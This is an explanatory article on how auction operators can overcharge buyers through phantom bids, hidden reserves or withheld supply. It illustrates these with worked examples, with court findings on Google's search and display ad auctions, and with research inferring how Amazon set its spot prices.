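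Now suppose the operator pretends that buyer 2 bid 6. Buyer 1 still receives 2 units, but its bill rises from 5 to 6. Buyer 1 cannot object, because a real rival bid of 6 would have produced the same bill. Buyer 2 sees no change. In general, the overcharge equals the increase in the false bid multiplied by the number of contested units. Here the operator could even claim a bid of just under 10, which would nearly double buyer 1's bill.

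Lovén and colleagues use this lie to extend the original trilemma from a single item to shared capacity. They prove that if each buyer's preferences can be summarized by a single value per unit, no static auction of such capacity can be revenue-optimal, strategyproof and credible at once. They count an auction as credible only if the operator could not profit from an undetectable lie under any set of bids that could occur.

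The proof also requires that buyers sometimes compete for the shared part. If buyer 1's value is always between 10 and 11 and buyer 2's is always between 1 and 2, buyer 2 can never compete for that part. The revenue-optimal auction then charges buyer 1 a total of 20 for its 2 units and buyer 2 a total of 1 for its single unit, whatever they bid. Both buyers know these prices in advance, so the operator has nothing to lie about.

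Customers cannot easily judge how much they might be overcharged, because the amount depends on how much capacity they share. The operator knows its network's internal layout, but customers and regulators generally do not. Lovén and colleagues suggest that operators might have to disclose that layout.

### What the simulations measured

Lovén and colleagues also simulated these lies on two networks of eight nodes each, one with 135 buyers per round and the other with 68. Each buyer wanted one task done. They ran 300 rounds for each combination of network, buyers' values and capacity, and measured the operator's extra revenue as a share of welfare, which is the total value of the service to the buyers who received it.

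Raising a rival's reported bid earned the operator between 0.003 and 0.02 percent of welfare when capacity was tight, while adding a phantom bid earned it between about 0.9 and 2.2 percent. Neither lie changed who was served, so they only moved money from buyers to the operator. When winners paid their own bids, neither lie earned the operator anything.

The first figure is tiny because the market was crowded, so each bid was close to the next. The simulated operator also raised each rival's bid by only half the amount the theory allows. Using the full amount would roughly double the gain, but it would still be very small. The phantom bid earned more because it affected many bills at once. The best phantom bid was just below the lowest winning bid. It won nothing but raised the price for every winner competing for the same capacity. Under the revenue-optimal rules, when there was spare capacity,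 the phantom bid earned at most 0.02 percent, because the reserve price already determined what winners paid.

These results are good evidence that an operator gains little by slightly altering a single reported bid in a busy market for single tasks, but they are much less informative about markets with few buyers. In the two-buyer example, welfare is 25, so the operator takes 4 percent of it by raising the false bid from 5 to 6, and almost 20 percent by raising it to just under 10.

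The simulation also gives only a lower bound on what a dishonest operator could take, because it used just one phantom bid per round, chosen from three candidates. An operator could instead charge each winner just under what it bid, as in the earlier example with the price of 9.99, and collect nearly all the value in the market. Even the lower bound is not trivial compared with the commissions of 5 percent or less that online auction sites once charged.

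### Holding capacity back

An operator that controls the supply can also withhold some of it. Suppose it has two identical machines, and three bidders who each want one bid 10, 8 and 3. Winners pay the highest losing bid. If the operator offers both machines, each winner pays 3 and the operator earns 6. If it offers only one, the winner pays 8, so the operator earns 2 more.

| What the operator does | It earns | Value of the machines to those who get them | Left to buyers after paying |
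|---|---|---|---|
| Offers both machines honestly | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Offers one and hides the other | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Offers both and adds a phantom bid of 7.99 | 15.98 | 18 | 2.02 |

Buyers do about equally badly whether the operator lies by inserting a phantom bid or by withholding a machine. But the phantom bid only moves money, whereas withholding destroys 8 of value because a machine that someone valued at 8 sits idle. Withholding also earns the operator much less, so an operator that can insert phantom bids without being caught has little reason to withhold.

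Withholding supply is attractive when the operator cannot tamper with the bids, perhaps because someone is checking them, or when the supplier does not run the auction at all. It is also hard to prove because the supplier still delivers everything it promised, so buyers don't see the shortfall that would expose a supplier that promised more than it had.

A supplier usually has to declare its capacity before it sees the bids, so withholding machines is a gamble. With bids of 10, 8 and 7, it would earn 14 by offering two machines but only 8 by offering one. Whether withholding raises its revenue on average depends on how much capacity there is compared with demand. Suppose ten bidders have values between 0 and 20, there is no reserve price, and the supplier has eight machines. If it offers all eight, the price averages 3.64 and it earns 29. If it offers five, the price averages 9.09 and it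 earns 45, but the total value of the machines to those who get them falls from 95 to 73.

A supplier can get much the same result without any deception. If it were free to set its own reserve price, it could openly set one of 10, offer all eight machines, and earn about 50. On average, about three of the machines would stand idle. *Strengthening Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results for Multi-Unit Auctions* (2026) treats restricting sales this way as a normal part of maximizing revenue. It studies an auction for sellers who don't know how buyers' values are distributed, where the number of units sold is capped using only the size of the market. A seller that announces such a cap is using its market power openly. If it instead claims to have only five machines, the damage is similar, but buyers cannot tell that it had a choice.

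### Why a separate auctioneer does not cure it

A supplier that does not run the auction may still receive a share of what buyers pay. If its share is half, it earns 3 by offering both machines in the example above and 4 by offering one. Offering one also earns more at any other share. Lovén and colleagues prove more generally that if a supplier has at least two units, enough buyers want them, and it receives a share of what they pay, then in some auctions it earns more by declaring one unit fewer, which lowers welfare. Their separation of the operator from the supplier does not remove this motive to withhold supply.

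The proof uses an extreme case. If there are exactly as many eager buyers as units and everyone else bids almost nothing, the honest price is close to the supplier's cost. Holding back one unit leaves an eager buyer without a machine, and that buyer's bid then sets a high price for the others. The proof shows that such auctions occur with some probability, but not how often, or whether a supplier would choose to withhold before seeing the bids. That choice depends on the kind of averages worked out above.

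Running costs strengthen the motive to withhold machines, because a supplier that receives half the revenue but pays all the costs saves the full cost of every machine it leaves switched off. A fee for each unit delivered weakens the motive. Suppose the supplier is also the operator, has no running costs, and receives half of buyers' payments plus a fee per machine. In the example, withholding one machine earns it 1 more from its share but loses it one fee, so it will offer both machines if the fee is greater than 1.

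### Paying a supplier not to withhold

The simplest fix is to pay the supplier a fixed fee per delivered unit, at least equal to the unit's cost, instead of a share of the price. The supplier then gains nothing by withholding units. But someone has to fund the fee, and the buyers' payments may not cover it. In the example, at 4 per machine, the supplier would be owed 8, but the buyers would have paid only 6.

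Lovén and colleagues propose a rule for paying the supplier an amount that buyers' payments can always cover. Everyone must know the supplier's cost per unit and some upper limit on its capacity. After the bidding, the operator calculates what the margin (buyers' payments minus running costs) would have been at every capacity from the declared figure up to that limit. The supplier receives its running costs plus the smallest of those margins.

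Suppose the machines cost nothing to run and everyone knows that the supplier has at most two. If it declares two, only the margin for two machines counts, and it receives 6. If it declares one, the margins are 8 for one machine and 6 for two, and it receives the smaller, which is still 6. Declaring fewer machines can only add margins to the comparison, and the rule always pays the smallest, so hiding machines never raises the supplier's profit, whatever the bids are. Among payment rules that never reward withholding and never pay out more than buyers pay in, this one pays the supplier the most.

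The rule removes the supplier's reason to withhold machines, but it does not always give the supplier a reason to offer them all. In the example, the supplier earns 6 either way. The upper limit on supply also matters a great deal. If all anyone knows is that the supplier has at most three machines, the operator must also consider the margin at three. With three machines and three bidders, there is no losing bid, so the price and the margin are both zero. The supplier then receives nothing beyond its costs, whatever it declares, and might prefer to leave the market.

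If the supplier declares one machine, the buyer pays 8 and the supplier receives 6. An independent operator could keep the remaining 2 or pass it on. If the operator and the supplier are the same company, the company keeps the 2 and again has a motive to withhold machines. The calculation also depends on real bids and an honest operator, so the rule can deter a supplier from withholding machines only when someone else runs the auction properly.

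Finally, the rule does not work if only the supplier knows its cost. For that case, Lovén and colleagues take a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983 to imply that no set of rules can always put the machines to their best use, make honesty the best strategy for both buyers and supplier, let everyone refuse a losing deal, and do without an outside subsidy, all at once. A fixed fee per unit still gets the supplier to offer every machine that costs less than the fee to run. Machines that cost more stay off, even when a buyer would have paid enough to cover the cost.

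## How have advertising platforms used the auctions they run?

Google runs the auctions for its search ads and supplies the ad space, and it keeps everything advertisers pay. Advertisers state the most they will pay for a click and owe nothing if nobody clicks.

### How a search ad gets its price

A results page has several ad slots, and the higher ones draw more clicks. In a position auction, the slots go to advertisers in order of their bids, and each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. This resembles a second-price auction, but it is not strategyproof, meaning an advertiser can sometimes gain by not bidding its true value. Suppose the top slot brings 100 clicks a day and the second slot 80, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 6 and 2. If all three bid their true values, the first advertiser pays 6 a click for the top slot and gains 400 a day. If it bids 5 instead,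 it gets the second slot at 2 a click and gains 640. It prefers the top slot only when the price there is below 3.60. Advertisers therefore tend to bid less than a click is worth to them, and how much less depends on what they expect the others to bid.

Google ranks ads by quality as well as bid, because an ad that nobody clicks earns it nothing. Quality depends mainly on how often Google expects people to click the ad, and on how relevant the ad and the page behind it are to the search. In a simplified version, an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its expected click rate. Suppose advertiser A bids 4 per click, and Google expects five clicks for every hundred times it shows the ad. Advertiser B bids 6, but Google expects only 2.5 clicks. A's ad scores 20 and B's scores 15, so A wins despite its lower bid. A then pays the least that would have kept it ahead, which is 15 divided by 5, or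 3 per click.

A's price thus depends on B's bid and on two predictions that Google makes, none of which A sees. In the simple second-price auction, an operator that wanted to charge more had to misstate a bid, but here it can instead change a prediction or how much the predictions count.

### Squashing, format pricing and random swaps

Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, described three such adjustments in his August 2024 opinion in *United States v. Google*, the government's antitrust case over search.

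Squashing narrows the gap between the advertisers' predicted click rates. If Google raises B's rate from 2.5 to 3, B's score rises from 15 to 18. A still wins, but its price per click rises from 3 to 3.60. Too much squashing reduces Google's revenue. At a rate of 3.5, B would score 21 and win the slot at 5.71 a click. People would still click B's ad only 2.5 times per hundred showings, so Google would collect 14.29 per hundred showings instead of the 18 it would collect from A with B's rate at 3.

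Format pricing concerns the extras that make an ad larger, such as additional links or a phone number. Suppose extra links raise A's click rate from 5 to 6 per hundred showings. Under the plain rule, A's price would fall to 2.50 a click, and Google would still collect 15 per hundred showings although A's ad now took up more of the page. Format pricing lets Google charge an amount it chooses for the extra clicks.

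The third adjustment, a randomized version of the second-price ranking, dates from 2019. When two ads have similar scores, Google sometimes swaps them. Suppose A and B have equal click rates and bid 8 and 6. Google swaps them half the time unless the higher bid is more than one and a half times the lower. A therefore gets the top slot only half the time, and must bid more than 9 to be sure of it. A will probably do so if a click is worth 10 to it. Its higher bid then raises the price for anyone who outranks it in another auction. Unlike squashing, which raises what advertisers pay for the same bids, random swaps push advertisers to bid more.

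Jerry Dischler, then head of Google's ads business, testified at the trial that auction changes had raised prices by about 5 percent for a typical advertiser and perhaps 10 percent for some queries. The government's economist, Michael Whinston, pointed to a Google document that put the price increase from one change, code-named Momiji, at 15 percent.

### What advertisers could see

An advertiser whose price rises from 3 to 3.60 cannot tell whether squashing or competition caused the increase. A would have paid the same 3.60 if B had instead raised its bid from 6 to 7.20. Dischler testified that Google tended not to tell advertisers about pricing changes. According to Judge Mehta's opinion, Google also preferred to raise prices in small steps, which advertisers would mistake for normal auction fluctuations.

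A careful advertiser could still notice a small price increase eventually. Suppose its average price per click typically varies randomly by 10 percent from day to day. It would need about a month of prices from before a 5 percent increase and another month from after it to be reasonably sure the price had gone up. It still wouldn't know whether Google had changed the auction or its rivals had raised their bids.

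The opinion also found that Google's reports on which searches had triggered an ad became less detailed over the years, and that advertisers could no longer opt out of keyword matching, in which Google shows an ad for searches similar to the ones the advertiser chose. The Justice Department's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of slides from the later hearings on remedies, quotes the opinion as calling both changes a degradation of the product.

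Google argued that advertisers were paying more because its ads had improved. The example with extra links shows the limit of that argument. If a click is worth 4 to A, then before the links A gains 5 per hundred showings, from five clicks at a price of 3. With the links it gets six clicks, and is better off at any price below about 3.17. Above that, Google takes more than the improvement is worth to A. Judge Mehta was not persuaded that quality explained the increases. He found that Google had profitably charged "supracompetitive prices", meaning prices above the level that competition would allow. He also saw no evidence that Google considered its rivals' prices when setting its own.

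This finding of market power does not establish that Google broke its auction rules. Google had told advertisers that they would pay the minimum needed to keep their position, and A's 3.60 is that minimum once Google has changed B's score. The promise left Google free to set the scores, so an outsider who checked every bill against the rule would have found nothing wrong. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia restated in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that Google broke the law by maintaining its monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements, which made it the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. The price increases were evidence of the power that those agreements protected, not the violation itself.

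### The inquiry into hidden reserve prices

In September 2025, Bloomberg Tax's *Amazon, Google Probed by FTC Over Search Advertising Practices* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Amazon and Google. Amazon auctions "sponsored" places among its product listings, and the FTC wanted to know whether it had disclosed the reserve prices for some of them. The FTC was also examining whether Google had increased the cost of ads without telling advertisers, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Investigates Advertising Practices of Amazon and Google*. The FTC and Amazon declined to comment.

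MediaPost's *Amazon, Google Reportedly Being Investigated For Search Ad Practices* reported that the FTC's consumer protection staff are running the inquiry, which seems to have grown out of an earlier antitrust case. A company can violate consumer protection law by misleading its customers, even if it is not a monopolist.

Hiding a reserve price may not do harm. Suppose two advertisers bid 10 and 6 for a single slot, and the platform has a hidden reserve of 7. The winner pays 7 and assumes that a rival bid that much. But in a true second-price auction, bidding 10 would have been the winner's best choice even if it had known about the reserve. As long as the platform set the reserve before it saw the bids, hiding it changes neither the winner's best bid nor the price it pays.

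Secrecy matters more when the platform learns from past bids. An advertiser that bids 10 every day against a rival's 6 shows the platform that it would pay up to 10. If the platform sets tomorrow's reserve at 9, the advertiser pays 9 and again assumes that a rival bid that amount. Each day's auction follows the rules, but advertisers should no longer bid their true value, because today's bid raises tomorrow's price. An advertiser that knew this would bid less or move some of its budget elsewhere. Disclosure also matters in a position auction, where advertisers have to guess their rivals' bids to decide how far below their own value to bid. It is not publicly known how Amazon set its reserves or whether they depended on earlier bids.

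Google discloses that its search ads have reserve prices, but not how it sets them for each query. The inquiry has not yet settled whether this disclosure is enough. A short news item from June, *FTC Investigates Amazon for Misleading Advertising Practices* (Miller, 2026), described the Amazon part of the inquiry as still under way. There was no finding against the company at that point.

### Google on both sides of the sale

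Google also sells ad space that belongs to others. When a reader opens a newspaper's website, a program called a publisher ad server decides which ad to put in each slot. Google acquired its ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), when it bought DoubleClick in 2008. The ad server can offer the slot to an ad exchange, such as Google's AdX, which runs an auction for it. Advertisers bid on exchanges through buying tools. Google offers Google Ads (formerly AdWords) for smaller advertisers and DV360 for large ones.

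For a single slot, Google could therefore act as the publisher's agent, the advertiser's agent and the auctioneer between them. The publisher is the supplier here, so Google's motive differs from its motive in search. AdX typically kept 20 percent of what a buyer paid. If a slot sells for 3 on AdX instead of 7 on a rival exchange, Google earns an exchange fee of 0.60 instead of nothing, but the publisher loses the higher price. Like the retail site with its own kettle, Google gains by steering the sale to itself, even at a lower price.

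In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in eastern Virginia, found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges for "open-web display" advertising, roughly the banner ads on independent websites. Her central finding was that Google had tied its ad exchange, AdX, to its publisher ad server, DFP. The huge number of advertisers on Google Ads could mostly bid only through AdX, and AdX offered real-time bids only to publishers that used DFP. The Justice Department's *Government Plaintiffs’ Rebuttal* (2025) quotes her finding that Google's employees understood that this restriction compelled publishers to use both products. She rejected the government's claim of a third monopoly, in the tools that advertisers use. In September 2026 she declined to break up the business and said Google would have to change its conduct instead, according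 to Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026).

Google responded to the tying claim by arguing that it had no duty to share its customers with competitors, and that keeping them on its own exchange helped protect them from fraud and low-quality sites. Rival exchanges say they lost an enormous amount of business because of the restriction. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* reported that Teads, an advertising company, sued Google in August 2026 and alleged that rival exchanges would have sold 6.88 trillion more ad showings between 2017 and 2023 if Google Ads had bid on all exchanges. That figure is a plaintiff's estimate for a hypothetical market, and it counts ad showings, not lost profit.

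### First Look

DFP used to offer each ad slot to exchanges one after another, ordered by the average price each had paid in the past. Under an arrangement the industry called First Look, however, AdX could bid in real time before the slot was offered to the others. DFP set AdX's floor price at the highest of its rivals' average prices, and AdX won the slot if it had a buyer willing to pay at least that much.

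Suppose a rival exchange has paid 2 on average for similar slots, but today it has a buyer willing to pay 7, while AdX has one willing to pay 3. AdX takes the slot for 2, and the rival never gets to bid. The publisher loses 5, and the slot goes to the buyer who values it less. The publisher doesn't see the loss because the offer of 7 never reaches it.

Google justified First Look by saying that it brought real-time competition into a system that had none. This is partly right, since the publisher earns more when AdX pays 2 and the rival would have paid only 1. But the same reasoning supports asking every exchange for a live bid, and DFP let only AdX bid live. Judge Brinkema found that First Look gave AdX an advantage over rival exchanges.

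### Last Look

Publishers responded with header bidding, adding code to their pages that requested live bids from several exchanges at once, before the page called DFP. The publisher then entered the best of these bids in DFP, which passed it to AdX as the price to beat. AdX buyers could therefore bid after everyone else, and only they knew what price they had to beat, an advantage that became known as Last Look.

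If a buyer on AdX values a slot at 8 and the best rival bid is 5.00, Last Look lets the buyer win the slot for 5.01 and gain 2.99. Without Last Look, the buyer would have to bid without knowing the rival's bid. With one rival, as in the 0-to-20 example, it would bid half its value, or 4, and lose. The rival would also bid half its value, so its bid of 5.00 means it values the slot at 10. Last Look thus gives the slot to the buyer who values it less, and the publisher receives one extra cent.

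Last Look lowers the publisher's revenue on average, even though AdX must beat the best rival offer by a cent to win any single sale. In this example, a rival that knows about Last Look still does best by bidding half of what the ad space is worth to it. The publisher then always receives about what the rival bid, even when the AdX buyer would have paid much more.

| Average result per slot | Sealed first-price auction | One buyer has Last Look |
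|---|---|---|
| Publisher receives | 6.67 | 5.00 |
| AdX buyer gains | 3.33 | 5.83 |
| Rival buyer gains | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| AdX buyer wins | 50% of slots | 75% of slots |

The publisher loses a quarter of its revenue, and the rival loses half its gains. The actual losses were probably smaller where AdX had several interested buyers. If two of them valued the slot at 8 and 7, their competing bids would raise the price from 5.01 to 7.

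Under Last Look, the operator shows one bidder what another has offered. A check of the bills would miss this favour, because nobody misstates a bid or charges more than the rules allow.

Google maintained that Last Look was a by-product of header bidding. DFP had always given AdX the best competing price as a floor, and when publishers began to enter live bids, those bids became the floor. This may well explain how Last Look began, but Google controlled the software and kept the arrangement for years. Judge Brinkema found that Last Look favoured AdX at the expense of rival exchanges. Other companies have since sued over it. One complaint, described by PPC Land, alleges that AdX could see the winning bid and then bid after everybody else.

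### Dynamic revenue sharing

Last Look showed AdX the offer it had to beat, and dynamic revenue sharing let it adjust its fee to do so. Suppose a buyer on a rival exchange bids 5.88. The rival keeps 15 percent and offers the publisher 5.00. A buyer on AdX bids 6, but the usual 20 percent fee would leave the publisher 4.80, so AdX would lose. Under dynamic revenue sharing, AdX could cut its fee on that sale to 0.99 and offer 5.01. The publisher gains a cent, and Google earns 0.99 instead of nothing. In a later version, AdX kept its average fee at about 20 percent by taking more than 20 percent on other sales where the bids left room.

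Google described this as a discount that let more sales go through and brought publishers more money, which is true of the sale in the example. But the rival would have won that sale by charging less, and it lost because AdX could match its offer by cutting its own fee on that sale alone. The rival could not do the same, because it had to bid before it knew what AdX would offer. An exchange gains little from lowering its fee on every sale when its largest competitor can undercut it one sale at a time, so publishers may pay higher fees in the long run. Judge Brinkema found that this practice, too, helped AdX win sales from rival exchanges.

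### Project Bernanke

In Project Bernanke, which began in 2013, Google changed the bids that its buying tool, Google Ads, sent to its ad exchange, AdX. AdX ran second-price auctions at the time, and Google Ads could submit the two highest bids from its own advertisers for each slot. A group of states led by Texas sued Google in 2020 and described the project in their complaint.

Suppose two Google Ads customers bid 10 and 6 for a slot, and nobody else bids more than the publisher's floor of 2. If Google Ads forwards both bids, the publisher gets 6, leaving fees aside. According to the states, Google Ads could instead lower or drop the second bid. The publisher then gets 2, the winning advertiser still pays 6, and Google Ads puts the remaining 4 into a pool.

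Google Ads then uses the pool to win slots it would otherwise have lost. Suppose its highest-bidding customer for another slot bids 4 and an outside buyer bids 5. Google Ads bids 6 on its customer's behalf and wins at a price of 5. It charges the customer 4 and takes the other 1 from the pool. That publisher gets 5 instead of the 4 it would have received from the outside buyer.

The pool of 4 can pay for four such purchases. Together, those four publishers gain exactly what the first publisher lost. The outside buyers lose four slots they valued more than Google's customers did. Google gains because more sales go through its tool and its exchange. According to an internal estimate that surfaced in the Texas case, the extra revenue was $230 million for 2013.

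Dropping a real second bid, unlike entering a phantom one, lowers the price and harms the seller. The first publisher sees a sale at 2 and assumes that demand was weak, while the advertiser sees a price of 6 that it was willing to pay. To discover the missing 4, they would have to compare records, but they deal with each other only through Google.

Google says Bernanke was an ordinary way to improve bidding, relied on data from Google's own advertisers, and won those advertisers more slots while raising publishers' revenue overall. In the example, publishers as a group break even, and with other numbers they could gain, but the first publisher loses either way. Judge Brinkema did not base her finding of liability on Bernanke, and the states' claims that it harmed publishers and rivals remain allegations.

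The same is true of Project Poirot, a 2017 programme in DV360, the buying tool for large advertisers. A complaint described by PPC Land alleges that Poirot cut bids on rival exchanges by as much as 90 percent while DV360 sent full bids to AdX. Google has said that it built Poirot to protect advertisers from exchanges that claimed to run second-price auctions but charged winners close to their full bids. Bidding less is the sensible response to such an exchange, as the experiment by Dianat and Freer illustrates. But Google was judging the honesty of its own exchange's competitors, and the main question is whether the cuts were in proportion to the cheating. In the 0-to-20 example, a bidder with one rival could reasonably cut its bid by around half if the exchange charged winners their full bids, and should cut it by less if there were more rivals. A cut of 90 percent would be hard to justify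 on that basis.

### One floor for every exchange

Publishers had one defence that did not depend on seeing the bids, which was to set a higher floor for AdX than for other exchanges. Suppose a publisher has a rival bid of 5.00 and knows only that the one AdX buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. The publisher's best floor for AdX is then 12.50. The AdX buyer buys three times in eight, and otherwise the publisher accepts the 5.00, so it gets 7.81 on average, as long as rivals keep bidding as they did before.

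In 2019, Google introduced unified pricing rules that stopped publishers using DFP from setting different price floors for different exchanges, including AdX. Publishers could still set different floors for different advertisers.

Setting the same price floor for every exchange can shift sales to the exchange whose buyers will pay more, even though a single floor sounds neutral. Suppose a publisher has two slots, each with one interested buyer. One buyer comes through AdX and values the slot at between 0 and 20. The other comes through a rival exchange and values the slot at between 0 and 10. Every value within each range is equally likely. With separate floors, the publisher would choose 10 and 5, and each slot would sell half the time. With a single floor, it would choose 6.67, and the AdX slot would sell two-thirds of the time and the rival's one-third. The publisher's average revenue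 for the two slots would fall from 7.50 to 6.67.

Google argued that the same advertiser can often reach a slot through several exchanges, so different price floors meant different prices for the same buyer and ad, and buyers would waste effort looking for the cheapest route. It also said a common floor was simpler and fairer once all exchanges competed in one auction. This argument has some merit where exchanges offer the same buyers, but Google Ads' customers could mostly reach the slots only through AdX, so publishers had good reason to treat AdX differently. Some publishers also wanted to avoid depending on one exchange, even if that meant losing some revenue. Judge Brinkema found the rules anticompetitive because they took away publishers' control over their own floors in a way that benefited AdX.

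### What the move to first-price auctions changed

Google introduced the unified pricing rules as it moved AdX from second-price to first-price auctions, a change it completed in September 2019. Many rival exchanges had already switched. The change did not apply to Google's search ads, where squashing and similar adjustments remained possible.

A winning bidder on the exchange now pays what it bid, so phantom bids and floors raised after the bidding can no longer raise the price it pays. Bernanke stopped working in its original form because dropping the second bid no longer lowers what the exchange owes the publisher. When Google made this change, it also ended Last Look and dynamic revenue sharing. Bids from header bidding now enter the same auction as AdX bids, and AdX buyers no longer see the header bids beforehand.

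Ending Last Look was a separate decision, though, and first-price rules did not require it. Those rules make a rival's bid more valuable to know. A second-price auction is strategyproof, so seeing the other bids in advance gains a bidder nothing. In a first-price auction, the buyer who values the item at 8 can use the same information to bid 5.01 instead of guessing. After the switch, an operator therefore has more to offer a bidder it favours. The losing bidder sees only that it lost, so it cannot tell from the result whether the auction was honest.

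The argument that first-price auctions are credible also assumes that the operator wants the highest price for the item. An operator that earns 20 percent on its own exchange and nothing on a rival's may prefer a bid of 5 there to a bid of 6 on the rival's. The buyer who wins at 5 pays what it bid and has no reason to complain. The buyer who bid 6 can tell that something is wrong only if it learns the winning price, and the publisher can tell only if it sees both bids in comparable form.

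Publishers still see little of how DFP selects winning bids. At the 2025 remedies hearings, the publishing executive Grant Whitmore compared DFP's final auction to pachinko, a Japanese game in which a ball falls through a field of pins. He could see some of the bids that went in and which one won, but not what happened in between. The Justice Department included his testimony in slides that collect the statements most favorable to its case, and he wanted Google to sell both DFP and AdX. His testimony does not prove that the auction chose wrongly.

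The switch to first-price auctions also does not control how buying tools charge advertisers or set their bids. A first-price rule on AdX determines what Google Ads pays the exchange for a slot, but not what it charges the advertiser, which typically pays per click while Google Ads buys individual showings. Google Ads can still earn a large margin on one slot and a small one on the next, and neither the advertiser nor the publisher can see the difference. A buying tool can also bid less on some exchanges than on others, as Poirot allegedly did, because each exchange has access only to the bid it receives.

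Several witnesses at the 2025 hearings supported a proposal to publish the code of DFP's final auction. Jay Friedman, who testified about its effect on advertisers, called that a positive step but said someone would also have to check that Google ran the published code and kept no "secrets on the back end".

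## Do cloud providers' spot prices come from a market?

Amazon owns everything sold on its spot market, whereas Google's ad exchange sells other companies' ad slots. From December 2009 to November 2017, customers bid for Amazon's idle machines. Amazon published the price of each type of machine but not how it arrived at that price. Several groups of researchers have tried to work out the method from the prices alone.

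### A public price and a private rule

Each bid was the most a customer would pay per hour for a certain type of machine in a certain place. All the winners paid the current spot price, and if that price later rose above a customer's bid, Amazon shut that customer's machine down. Customers who could not risk a shutdown rented the same type of machine "on demand", at a fixed and usually higher rate, and kept it as long as they liked.

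Amazon announced that the spot price "changes periodically based on supply and demand", which most people took to mean an auction. Suppose Amazon has five spare machines and seven customers bid 50, 45, 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20 cents. The five highest bidders each get one. The price is 25 cents if the highest losing bid sets it, or 30 cents if the lowest winning bid does. Researchers have used both rules because Amazon never said which it used.

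### Telling a formula from a market

In *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (2013), Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues tested whether bids set the price. They used 64 price histories covering eight machine types in four regions, with either Windows or Linux. Most of the histories ran from late November 2009 to July 2010. For every possible bid, they calculated the fraction of the time it would have kept a machine running.

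In nearly all the spot markets, the share of time a bid would have been high enough rose in an oddly straight line as the bid increased. The line usually ended at a bid that would have worked more than 95 percent of the time. A spot price that spends equal time at every level within a range produces this pattern. Suppose a machine costs $1 an hour on demand and its spot price varies evenly between 40 and 45 cents. A bid of 41 cents is then high enough about a fifth of the time, 42 cents two-fifths of the time, and 45 cents all the time.

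Independent customers are unlikely to have all bid this way by chance in 64 markets. As a share of the on-demand price, the range was the same for different Linux machines and in every region except Virginia, including California, Ireland and Singapore. Customers also had little reason to bid inside the range. In the example, a customer who bids 42 cents keeps losing its machine and could avoid nearly all the interruptions by bidding 3 cents more.

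Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues found a formula that reproduces these movements. On average, each price change reverses 70 percent of the previous one. The formula also adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 39 percent of the range's width. In the example, a rise of 2 cents is followed by an average fall of 1.4 cents, give or take about 2 cents. If the new price would fall outside the range, the formula draws another random amount. The same two percentages fit seven of the eight types of Windows machine in Singapore.

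Three further tests pointed the same way:

- Use of three IBM clouds rose and fell with the working week, but the spot prices had no weekly cycle.
- If real bids had sometimes pushed the price above a hidden minimum, the average price should have been above the middle of the range. In the eight markets checked, it was slightly below.
- In simulated auctions, a reserve price that moved according to the formula produced the straight line, and a fixed reserve price did not. This held for three different guesses about how customers bid.

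The researchers concluded that Amazon probably used a hidden reserve price that moved randomly within a narrow range, and that the spot price usually equalled it. They suspected that Amazon usually had more spare machines than bidders. On average, prices stayed within the range 98 percent of the time. The researchers think real bids set the higher prices seen in the other 2 percent.

Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda later told the trade magazine DCD that 98 percent of the price traces from the first two years were consistent with an artificial algorithm. The published figure is narrower, because it is an average share of time from data that end in July 2010. It also relies on the inference that every price inside the range was a reserve price.

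In the first weeks after the public launch, prices looked like those of an ordinary auction with a fixed reserve price. The random range appeared abruptly in January 2010 and had disappeared just as abruptly by October 2011, days after a conference accepted an early version of the paper. The timing suggests that the paper may have prompted the change, but Amazon changed its pricing several times in those years, including once to close a loophole that let customers time their bids to get part of an hour free.

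### What else could have moved the price

Irwin, Shenoy and colleagues argue in *The Price is (Not) Right* that Amazon's shutdown rule tied the price to supply and demand. Suppose all five machines in the earlier example are in use and a new customer bids 60 cents. Someone has to lose a machine, and Amazon had promised to shut down only the machines of customers whose bids were below the price. So the price has to rise above 30 cents. The same happens if Amazon needs a machine back for an on-demand customer.

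This argument works only when machines are scarce. If Amazon has ten spare machines and the same seven bids, nobody has to lose a machine, and the rule lets Amazon set any price. If it raises the price from 22 to 32 cents, two customers lose their machines while six machines stand idle. This follows the rule, because the new price is above both customers' bids.

The two accounts are therefore compatible, with scarcity setting the price when machines ran short and a formula setting it otherwise. Irwin and colleagues describe an experiment that supports the role of scarcity. Researchers requested on-demand machines while spot prices were high, and the higher the spot price, the more often Amazon turned them down for lack of capacity.

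Irwin and colleagues also point out that Amazon, as the only supplier, could move the price by withholding machines. An outsider would find this hard to distinguish from a changing reserve price. But withholding machines can set a price inside the range only if customers have placed real bids there, and few had reason to.

The finding for 2010 may not hold for later years. In *Deconstructing the 2017 Changes to AWS Spot Market Pricing*, Baughman, Caton and colleagues (2019) found that prices changed less often at weekends in the second half of 2017. They counted price changes rather than comparing price levels, but Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues had looked for a weekly rhythm and found none. Real demand may therefore have mattered more by 2017.

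Very high prices are ambiguous too. One morning in January 2016, the price of a large machine in California jumped from well under $1 to about $2, and then to $22.08, where it stayed for three and a half hours. Wolski, Krintz and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing*, doubt that any customer would bid that much for a machine that cost $1.19 on demand when they wrote. They suspect that Amazon set a hidden reserve price high enough to keep everybody out.

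Steve Fox, who runs a company that resells Amazon's services, gave DCD another explanation. He said customers placed very high bids to avoid interruptions, expecting to pay the usual low price. When several did so at once, one of those bids set the price. Amazon eventually capped prices at ten times the on-demand rate. A price that stayed at the cap is consistent with either explanation.

### Does a hidden reserve price break a promise?

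Agmon Ben-Yehuda told DCD that the problem was Amazon's description of its prices as based on supply and demand, which people relied on, rather than its use of a reserve price or even its changes to that reserve price.

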